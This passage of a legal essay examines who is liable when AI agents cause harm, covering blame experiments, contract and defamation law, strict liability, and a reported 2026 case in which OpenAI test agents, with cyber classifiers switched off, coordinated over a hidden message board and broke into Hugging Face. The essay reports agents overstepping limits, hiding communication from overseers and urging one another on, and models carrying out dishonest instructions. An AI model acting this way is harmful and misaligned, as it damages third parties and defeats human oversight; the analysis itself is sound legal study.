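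Having no accomplice to blame also matters less than having no one to blame for the crime itself. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot companion about his plan, and it had called the plan "very wise". Krook thinks a human friend who said the same would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. Even without an accomplice to blame, a court could still convict and sentence Chail.

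When a user orders one crime and the agent commits a more serious one of the same kind, English law leaves a wider gap than Krook suggests. He thinks the user may be liable for having foreseen the more serious crime as a possibility, and he cites a 1985 Privy Council case. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that the accused intended to assist or encourage the more serious crime.

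Krook would close the gap with new offences. Users and hired humans would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for risks to society as a whole. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a separate crime. Strict liability guarantees a defendant by dropping the requirement of blame, which looks harsh in the student's case.

Krook also discusses a more promising idea from Australian law, where judges have inferred a company's state of mind from the systems it operates. A company that sells an agent able to log in anywhere, tests it carelessly and ignores complaints has shown disregard for other people's computers, even if no director thought about it. This would let a court blame Harbour for its own conduct.

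### Whom people blame

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who deserves blame, but ordinary people readily assign it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Participants read a story in which money disappears from hundreds of bank accounts. In the basic version, a user asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides on its own to hack a bank. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

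In the first experiment, participants gave the AI system an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45. The next two experiments varied who chose the goal and who chose the hacking. Some versions also swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and Brown carried it out.

| Version of the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
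| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever chose the hacking, but they blamed the human more than the AI system for the same decision. Brown received a blame score of 94, and the AI system received 74. When both parties knew about the hacking, Brown received 87 whether he gave the order or followed it. Whether the AI system had also chosen the goal made almost no difference, which suggests that people care more about who selected the harmful means than about autonomy in general.

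The fourth experiment added a developer. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had learned from tests that the system could suggest ways to attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI system's at 49, and thought the developer was best placed to foresee the harm. In another version, Brown asked only for money and went shopping, and the developer had neglected its safety tests. Participants rated the developer and the AI system as causing the loss to a similar degree. Brown's ratings were well below his ratings in the earlier experiment without a developer, even though he had ignored the developer's advice not to leave the system unsupervised.

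This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, since blame moved from the user towards the company. But the participants had read a short text stating as fact that the developer had cut corners. After a real accident, the operator's mistake is usually visible at once, while evidence about the developer's testing may emerge only years later, or never.

The fifth experiment is relevant to sub-agents because the researchers split the AI system into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. Brown gave the same instruction as before, but his average blame rating fell from 50 to 28. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and the groups' average ages were 38 and 45. If the effect is real, a company could make its customers look less responsible just by describing its product as a team of agents.

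Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study went on holding humans responsible, but this does not count against the idea of a responsibility gap, although Carro and Lagnado think it does. Matthias and Sparrow argued that blaming anyone would be unfair, and they never predicted that people would refrain from it. The high ratings for the AI system may even make the problem worse. Danaher has called this a "retribution gap", in which people want to see someone punished but nobody can punish the party they blame most.

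The ratings are more useful for predicting verdicts. In England juries decide the most serious criminal cases, and for some offences they must judge whether the accused was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. A jury of people like these participants would probably treat someone who ordered a crime far more severely than someone who gave a vague instruction. It might also be reluctant to convict a user after hearing that a developer had been careless.

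Such ratings cannot settle what the legal rule should be. Nobody asked the participants who could afford to pay, who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, or how companies would respond if the law followed the ratings. Some of the patterns are also poor guides to justice, since a user's liability should not halve because an engineer split the software into two components.

### The attraction of a vague instruction

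The participants' leniency towards vague instructions is more troubling in light of research on why people give them. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied this with more than 8,000 participants in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

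Other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. When they had to write explicit rules, which meant telling the machine to lie if they wanted it to, about three-quarters stayed honest. When they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% did. The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human helpers and for large language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Added safeguards reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

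The stakes were small, and cheating at dice is very different from hacking a bank. Still, the experiments cast doubt on an assumption behind the responsibility gap, that users are innocent of harmful acts they did not specify. Some are, and the guesthouse owner may be one of them. Others may prefer a vague instruction because it lets them profit from dishonesty without asking for it. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the vague user little more than half the blame they gave the explicit one. If a court did the same without asking why the instruction was vague, dishonest users would have a good reason to say as little as possible.

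## Rules that name a responsible person without tracing a cause

The guesthouse owner may escape most of the blame because the instruction was vague, and Harbour can dispute every step between a missing safeguard and the rival's £60,000 loss. Some legal rules would shorten the argument by holding a person responsible because of their role, such as running a business, keeping an animal or making a product. A claimant still has to show that the machine, animal or product caused the harm, but usually does not have to identify the human decision that led to it.

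### Contracts that nobody read

Judges accepted long ago that a machine can make a contract for its owner. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that whoever sets up a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting it as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by paying. In 2007 the English High Court took a similar view of software that sold insurance. The insurers had set the terms in advance, so every policy the software issued bound them, even before they knew about it.

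In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) applied this reasoning to programs that traded with each other. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency using software that its director, Mr Boonen, had designed. If the exchange supplied no price data, the software offered ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran the exchange, failed to make necessary changes to its systems. As a result, its program stopped producing orders, the fallback price took effect overnight, and the exchange matched B2C2's offers with automatic buy orders for two other customers. Quoine reversed the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

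Four of the five judges held that the contracts were valid because both sides had chosen to deal through programs, even though neither had known that the trades would happen or on what terms. Quoine argued that the buyers had made an obvious mistake about the price. A court can undo a contract if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. They chose the programmer's, because a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer has provided for. They would also count anything he learned before the contract was complete, so that nobody could notice an error, leave the software running and then claim not to have known about it when they wrote the program. The defence failed because Boonen had picked the fallback price to protect his firm in unusual conditions,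 and because the buyers' mistake was about the market, not the terms of the contract.

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and wanted to ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen himself had reported a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning.

The majority's approach is hard to apply to AI agents, which can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the booking agent mistypes the price of a £120 room as £1.20, and a traveller's agent books it for all of August while the traveller is asleep. The traveller's agent may have noted in its log that the price was obviously an error, but no programmer had told it to exploit errors. Boonen was a director of the firm that made the trades, whereas the engineers who built these two agents work for companies that have no part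 in the sale. A court would find no guilty programmer, so the guesthouse owner would have to honour the booking. Under Mance's test she could avoid honouring it, because any traveller would see that £1.20 was a mistake. His test seems better for agents, since it does not reward people for knowing less about what their software does. English judges could adopt it, because Singapore decisions do not bind them.

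On either test, the contract binds the person for whom the program was dealing, however careful that person was.

### What a chatbot tells customers

Responsibility for a chatbot's statements also depends first on whose chatbot it is. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him that he could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days. A linked page on the same website gave the correct rule, which did not allow claims after travel.

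Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

Moffatt still had to prove that Air Canada had been careless. Rivers found that it had, because the airline could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Rivers reached this finding without learning how the chatbot worked or who had tested it. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for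 legal scholars, called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. That criticism is fair, but it is hard to imagine an English judge allowing an airline to deny responsibility for its own website.

The UKJT expects much the same result in England. According to Slaughter and May, another law firm, it thinks a court would probably treat statements by a chatbot on a business's website as made by or for that business. To decide whether the business was negligent, the court should consider careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, rather than the false output itself. A foundation model's developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users, according to A&O Shearman. A business's main protection is to label the output clearly as AI-generated and say that nobody has reviewed it. A court is then less likely to treat the statement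 as the business's own, though the business may still be making an implied claim about how well it tested the tool.

These rules determine whose statement it was, but the claimant must still prove carelessness. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, if a false statement leads someone to make a contract with the person responsible for it, that person must prove that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. A business that let software write the statement and never read it would struggle to prove that it believed what the statement said.

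### The false hygiene claim

Suppose the booking agent posts on the owner's web page that the rival failed a hygiene inspection. A couple read it and book with the owner, paying £80 more than the rival would have charged. They could claim that sum from her under the 1967 Act, because the statement appeared in her name and she had no grounds for believing it. Deceit would be harder to prove. The UKJT thinks it requires somebody to have known enough about what the AI would say and to have intended people to act on it, or to have been reckless about its truth. An owner who told the agent to say whatever would win bookings might be reckless.

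The rival did not rely on the post, so it cannot sue for misrepresentation. Its natural claim is in defamation, which protects the person the statement is about and has never required proof of carelessness. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic sketch about a churchwarden named Artemus Jones, whom it believed it had invented. A barrister of that name sued and won because readers had taken the sketch to be about him. Proving she never meant to harm the rival would therefore not help the owner. If a company runs the rival guesthouse, the company must also show that the post caused or was likely to cause it serious financial loss.

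The dispute would be about who published the post. In its January draft, the UKJT divided possible defendants into primary publishers, who create a statement, and secondary publishers, who spread it. Mishcon de Reya explain that the final statement replaced these categories with a single test of whether the person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A person is more likely to have done so if they reviewed the text before publication, or deliberately deployed the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business.

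The owner did not review the post. But she runs a business, and filling rooms usually involves advertising them, so publishing was part of the job of an agent with access to her web page. That probably makes her a publisher. She would have a stronger argument that she wasn't one if the agent had opened an account on a review site by itself and posted there under an invented name, since she had never given it access to that site.

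Harbour sold an agent that publishes things for customers and ran it on its own servers, so it may well have participated too. Norr was less directly involved. But *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the UKJT's suggestion that even a developer that only licensed its model could be a publisher if it has enough practical ability to prevent further publication. That might apply to Norr if it kept supplying the model after the rival complained and the agent was still repeating the claim.

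Defences are a further difficulty. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 gives a defence to people who merely help to spread a statement, if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect that they were contributing to a defamatory statement. Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives one to a review site that can show somebody else posted the statement. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that it is unclear how either would apply to AI output, since a court may not accept that an AI-generated statement has a "poster". Whittaker adds that several common defences will not be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. The public interest defence, for example, requires the defendant to have reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest, and nobody at the guesthouse had any belief about the post.

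Reviewing a post therefore makes the owner more likely to count as its publisher, but she has fewer defences if she doesn't review it. She should still review it, because she could then delete the false claim.

### Duties that a business cannot hand over

Vicarious liability does not cover an AI's own acts, because software cannot commit a legal wrong, but it can still cover the acts of people who use AI. If the owner's receptionist saw the false post, doubted it and published it anyway, the receptionist would have committed a wrong and the owner would probably have to pay damages.

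Some duties stay with an organisation no matter who does the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson that the council had contracted out. The Supreme Court held that the council could not delegate its duty of care, so it would be liable if the contractor's staff had been careless. Such duties arise mainly when a vulnerable person is in the defendant's care and has no control over how the defendant provides it, as in schools, hospitals, prisons and care homes. Employers also cannot delegate their duty to provide staff with a safe system of work.

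The UKJT added these duties to its final statement, and they may require an NHS trust to pay for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool. They cover some of the cases that vicarious liability does not.

Two limits remain. The first is that the contractor must have been negligent, which is one of the conditions Lord Sumption listed in *Woodland*. The trust is liable under that rule if a developer tested its tool carelessly. But if everyone took proper care and the tool still missed a tumour, a court could hold the trust liable only by treating a machine's failure like a person's carelessness. Mishcon de Reya describe the UKJT's conclusion broadly enough to include this case, but the rule in *Woodland* does not cover it. The second limit is that most victims are not in anybody's care. Neither the owner nor Harbour, for example, had taken on any duty to look after the rival guesthouse.

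### Animals and their keepers

Strict liability does not require anyone to have been careless. British and EU legislation imposes it for several kinds of things that can cause harm without anyone directing them.

| Rule | Who pays | For what | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals Act 1971, dangerous species | The keeper, who owns or possesses the animal | Any damage it causes | The victim was wholly at fault, accepted the risk or, in most cases, was trespassing |
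| Animals Act 1971, other species | The keeper | Damage that was likely, or likely to be severe, because of a trait the keeper knew about | The same |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | The producer, own-brand seller or importer | Death, injury and damage to private property from a defective product | The defect arose after supply, or nobody could yet have discovered it |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | The manufacturer, or others such as the importer if it is outside the EU | Injury to people, and damage to their property or data outside purely professional use | Similar, but narrower for defects that arise while the manufacturer controls updates |
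| Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | The vehicle's insurer | Injury and property damage when an automated vehicle drives itself | The victim's own carelessness |

Under the Animals Act, a tiger's keeper is liable for any damage it causes, even if it has been gentle for years. The keeper of a horse or dog is liable only if the damage results from a trait that is unusual in the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened several horses, which broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where a driver collided with one of them. Their keepers had fenced the field properly. The House of Lords still held them liable, by three votes to two, because they knew that horses, though normally docile, bolt when they panic.

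The Act does not apply to software, but Parliament could use it as a model. The rule for horses fits an agent that behaves well until it gets stuck and then looks for other people's passwords. If Harbour knew of that trait, it would have to pay, however good its safeguards were. But the rule requires actual knowledge, so a company that never tested its agent could escape liability. The rule for tigers would avoid this problem, because Parliament would define a class of agents by what they can do, such as logging in to strangers' systems, and the keeper's knowledge would not matter.

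It would also have to decide who the keeper is. The owner only has an account, while Harbour runs the agent, can see what it is doing and can shut it down, so Harbour is closer to possessing it. If the owner downloaded an open-weight model and ran the agent on her own computer, she would be its keeper.

### Defective products

Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for products that are less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which bags were infected. The High Court held the authority liable because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. It also held that the defence for undiscoverable defects did not cover a risk that experts knew about.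 Later judges have taken a more flexible view of what the public can expect, but the authority's position still resembles that of a developer that knows its agents sometimes do harm but cannot tell in advance which tasks will go wrong.

The Act may not apply to such a developer, because it defines a product mainly as "goods", and Whittaker reports the UKJT's view that a system that is purely software is unlikely to qualify. An agent that manages a pensioner's heating might turn it off during a frost, so that the pipes burst and ruin her carpets. If the agent came built into a boiler, the boiler's producer is strictly liable, but if she downloaded it as an app, she probably has to prove negligence. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) lists product liability among the tools that, in the UKJT's view, already let English law deal with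 AI harms, but product liability is unavailable for most agents.

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. On 8 October 2026 the Commission opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, its project page, the provisional proposals would:

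- define "product" to include software and AI systems, even if a customer downloads them
- add online marketplaces and some other intermediaries to those who may have to pay
- let courts presume a defect in some cases, unless the producer disproves it
- compensate people for the destruction or corruption of data

It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and legislation would take longer.

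The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products, according to the law firm Weightmans. CMS adds that claimants can obtain documents from defendants and, in some circumstances, rely on a presumption that the product was defective. Courts may also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products placed on the market after that date. Claimants will sue under these national laws, which may differ because each state can decide whether to withhold the defence for undiscoverable defects. An agent already on sale falls under the older rules, although under the directive's preamble, a product counts as newly placed on the market when an update substantially modifies it.

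None of this would help the rival guesthouse. Even if Harbour's agent were a defective product, the rival could not recover its lost business income under the 1987 Act, which covers injury and damage to private property. The EU directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. The Commission's proposal on data might help, but only if it covered business records such as reservations and the cancelled bookings counted as corrupted data. Product liability exists mainly to protect consumers from physical harm, and redefining "product" does not change which losses it covers.

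The company that supplied the rival's booking system could also be a defendant if poor security let the sub-agent in. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the October 2026 budget committed the government to consult next year on who should be liable for such breaches. The consultation could lead to rules that place the loss on a company with no connection to the agent.

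### Self-driving vehicles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which ministers are bringing into force in stages, is the most complete British scheme for a machine that makes its own decisions. A vehicle can be authorised to drive itself only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. This company will usually be the manufacturer or the software's developer. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the ability to keep the vehicle safe and legal. A regulator can fine it, order it to fix a problem or require it to compensate people affected, and concealing safety information is a crime.

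The person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over when the vehicle gives proper warning. This protection would not have covered the safety driver in Uber's Arizona crash, because she was supervising a test vehicle rather than riding in an authorised one.

Under the 2018 Act, the insurer normally pays the victim directly, rather than the authorised entity, and nobody has to prove that the driver or the software company was at fault. After paying, the insurer can claim from whoever was legally responsible, so the dispute about the software and what caused the accident is between companies that can afford experts. Bevan (2019), in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, reads the Law Commission's questions about defective vehicle software as concerned mainly with these later claims.

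A similar scheme for agents would require Harbour to obtain authorisation and buy insurance before selling one. Its insurer would pay the rival £60,000 and then decide whether to pursue Norr. The car scheme works because every car has a registration number and compulsory insurance, and because a car can injure only people near it. An agent can run on a rented server in another country, and its victims could be anywhere. A scheme limited to powerful commercial agents would be more practical, but it would not help someone attacked with an unregistered agent.

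### California's ban on one defence

California has made a much smaller change. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. Such a defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". Claimants have begun to rely on the section in court.

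Defendants had rarely raised the defence that the section addresses. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of the bill, records no defendant who had used it successfully and cites Air Canada as one that had tried. It quotes a news report that the airline had called its chatbot a "separate legal entity". But those words were the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument, so even this example is doubtful.

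Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as barring all evidence of how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature (2025) amended the bill that September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. Subdivision (c) now preserves any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

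In the guesthouse case, Harbour could therefore still argue that:

- the agent would have broken in even with the safeguard that the rival says was missing
- no reasonable company could have foreseen a break-in
- the stranger who planted hidden instructions was to blame, or Norr was, or the rival had ignored its own alerts

Harbour could not argue that the agent's own decision to break in, rather than anything Harbour did, caused the loss. The rival would still have to prove that Harbour owed it a duty, breached that duty and so caused the loss. A supporter told the committee that the bill did not make any claimant's case easier to prove.

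An argument is difficult to assess when it uses the agent's autonomy as evidence of something else. Harbour might say that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behaviour because it was so unlike anything in testing. Subdivision (c) appears to allow that argument because it is about foreseeability, even though the argument relies on much the same facts as the banned defence. A judge would have to distinguish "the agent did it, so we did not" from "we had no reason to expect it". The distinction is sound, but a jury may not always notice it.

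A defendant could also use the reference to another "entity" to ask the jury to assign 40% of the fault to the agent. A court should refuse, since the agent cannot pay its share and granting the request would bring back the banned defence in another form.

Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*, a lawyers' commentary, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban does not select a responsible person, because it stops the developer, the deployer and the user alike from using the AI's autonomy as an excuse. English law probably reaches a similar result without a statute, if judges follow the UKJT in rejecting that excuse. The Californian section settles the point from the start of a case, which could spare a claimant from litigating it through an appeal.

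### Certainty and control

The arrangements test also applies whether or not the person was careless, but nobody could know before a trial who had "undertaken the arrangements necessary" for a break-in. People usually know in advance that they are an animal's keeper, a product's manufacturer or a vehicle's insurer, so they can set prices and take precautions.

That certainty has a measurable value. If Harbour's million tasks a year lead to 100 break-ins, as assumed earlier, and each costs £60,000, the total is £6 million, or £6 per task. If Harbour is strictly liable, it can add £6 to its price or spend less than that on blocking unfamiliar logins. If the owner is strictly liable, she faces a tiny chance of a bill that could close her business, and she can do little to avoid it except not use the agent.

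Strict liability could still be unfair to Harbour, which controls the logins but did not train the model and may be a far smaller company than Norr. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that responsibility for preventing harm should rest with whoever is best able to do so, which for some failures will be the developer. The vehicle scheme could reconcile this principle with the need for certainty by giving the victim one obvious source of payment and leaving the companies to divide the loss by fault afterwards. The scheme would protect Harbour only if Norr could not use its standard contract to rule out Harbour's claim against it. Otherwise the loss would stay with whichever company had the least bargaining power.

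When people deal with the agent as the owner's, however, it is reasonable to hold her to its contracts and published statements. She had little control over them, but she chose to let the agent deal with people in her name. A customer who accepts a price or believes a statement on her website cannot see which of three companies controlled the software and should not have to find out. This reasoning does not extend to the break-in, because the rival had never dealt with her or her agent before the sub-agent logged in.

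## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, while working on a task that did not require it. Unlike the invented guesthouse break-in, this case does not require choosing among several parties such as Norr, Harbour and the guesthouse owner. OpenAI had trained the models, built the system that ran them and set the task, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. OpenAI and its critics still disagree on many points.

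### From a hacking test to a break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks requires an agent to exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI used the test to measure what its models could do and to decide what safeguards they would need. When it disclosed its role, OpenAI (2026) said it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had deliberately switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. This was sensible because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But it left an isolated test environment as the main barrier between the agents and everyone else's computers.

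Warning signs appeared weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team fixed the weaknesses it had found, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

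By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Those stuck on their tasks began looking for solutions on outside services, and on 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems, where they took control of servers and obtained some private data. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day.

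OpenAI later called the incident a warning that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This description is probably accurate. Nobody has alleged that an employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the attack did not help the agents. Most already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. But the description covers only what people told the agents to do. People also decided which safeguards to leave off and whether to resume the tests after 5 July.

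### Two lawsuits and OpenAI's replies

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026), LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents used a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking statute and thereby the state's Unfair Competition Law. LASST is asking for a court order that would stop OpenAI, including its agents, from entering computer systems without authorisation, and is not seeking damages.

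Hugging Face is not a party to the case, so LASST has to show that the incident harmed LASST itself. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. This may be enough, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue the insurer Aetna under the same law after the association diverted staff time to oppose one of Aetna's policies. OpenAI could reply that an advocacy group chooses which incidents to work on. OpenAI has said publicly only that the incident was serious and that the suit is "completely without merit".

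Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, filed a separate suit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which broadly means unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its safety. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it worked. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta is seeking penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

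Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. His point about other labs has some basis, since Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

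However, using the comparison with other labs as a legal defence could also hurt OpenAI. An industry's usual practice is evidence of what counts as reasonable care. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), an English judge excused shipyards for the years in which the whole trade had ignored the danger of noise, but held them liable for deafness caused after 1963, when good ear protection and official advice were available. OpenAI could hardly call the danger unforeseeable if every major lab had identified it before July 2026, but the comparison would help OpenAI more if they identified it only afterwards.

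The two sides also disagree about who first noticed the loss of control. The California Attorney General says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The answer affects how bad OpenAI's monitoring looks, which is central to the state's case. It matters less for Hugging Face's losses, because on either account the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, was over before 19 July.

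Neither suit had led to a reported ruling by early December 2026.

### Whether EU law covers a laboratory test

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their yearly sales for failing to assess and reduce serious risks, without having to prove that anyone suffered a loss. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including whether the intrusions had affected organisations in the EU. According to *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was still assessing their answers on 4 December, and people familiar with the matter expected formal investigations to open that month or in January.

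The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The legal experts who doubted the Commission's reach in October did so because both companies' incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats whether the Act covers escaping models as an open question. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

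The Act's text partly supports each side. Providers of the most powerful models must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if nothing that happens before release could matter. But that duty applies to providers of models on the market, and OpenAI's prototype was never going to be on the market. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not describe as a pre-release model and which copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The exclusion also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but that exception is hard to apply to a test that reached the real world by accident.

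Timing could be another point of dispute, because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, although the duties had applied for a year.

### The five tests applied to OpenAI

Neither Californian suit is a negligence claim. To compare the tests, suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI in England for the cost of investigating the attack and rebuilding its systems.

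Under the arrangements test, the break-in is part of OpenAI's project only if a court describes that project broadly, as with the guesthouse. The test would be easy to apply if the agents had written a short story. OpenAI chose the tasks, supplied the computers and started the agents, so nobody else could claim to have undertaken the arrangements for the story. But OpenAI arranged a test, and the agents organised the break-in themselves, dividing up the work and waiting for one another's signals. A court that wanted to name somebody would name OpenAI, since there is no other candidate, but it would do so without considering OpenAI's precautions, which are most of what the parties are arguing about.

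OpenAI has published better evidence for the but-for test than most defendants would. It normally uses software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not do so for these tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is close to an admission that monitoring would have prevented the breach. OpenAI's lawyers could still point out that the company had improved its monitors with hindsight, so the version available in early July might have missed the signs. Someone would also have had to act on the alert in time.

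OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. This sounds decisive, but it may not be when many agents run at once. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a 10% chance of starting a break-in, and the ChatGPT setup cuts this to 0.1%. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of them still starts a break-in is

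1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

The setup would then probably not have prevented the break-in. If each agent's original chance was 1%, the same hundredfold cut leaves an overall risk of about 11%, and the setup probably would have prevented the break-in. A court would need to know the original chance as well as the size of the reduction. The agents were also far from independent, since one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

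Hugging Face would do better to rely on the decision to resume testing. If OpenAI had waited until it understood what its agents had been doing, none of them would have entered Hugging Face on 11 July. The dispute would then be about whether a reasonable company would have waited. The leaders who dealt with the July incident lacked information that a team at OpenAI had held since late May. This might excuse the leaders personally, but it would help OpenAI much less, because failing to pass on a warning can be careless. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

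The intervening act argument is more interesting here than it was for the guesthouse because the agents wrote down their reasoning. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another stopped because it thought its instructions did not cover harming a real company, then resumed when a third agent posted a message telling it to go. Some agents refused to take part. If people had behaved like this, a court would probably treat those who went ahead as having made a free, deliberate and informed choice. But responsibility cannot pass to an agent, however clearly it recognises that it is doing wrong, so its choice should not break the chain of causation. The refusals may help Hugging Face's case, since they suggest that better training or instructions could have made more agents refuse.

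OpenAI calls the incident "unprecedented" and California calls it foreseeable, and both could be right. No one had seen an attack quite like this, but a company that makes a model more willing to hack, gives it hacking tasks and sees agents reach the internet without permission should foresee unauthorised access to other people's computers.

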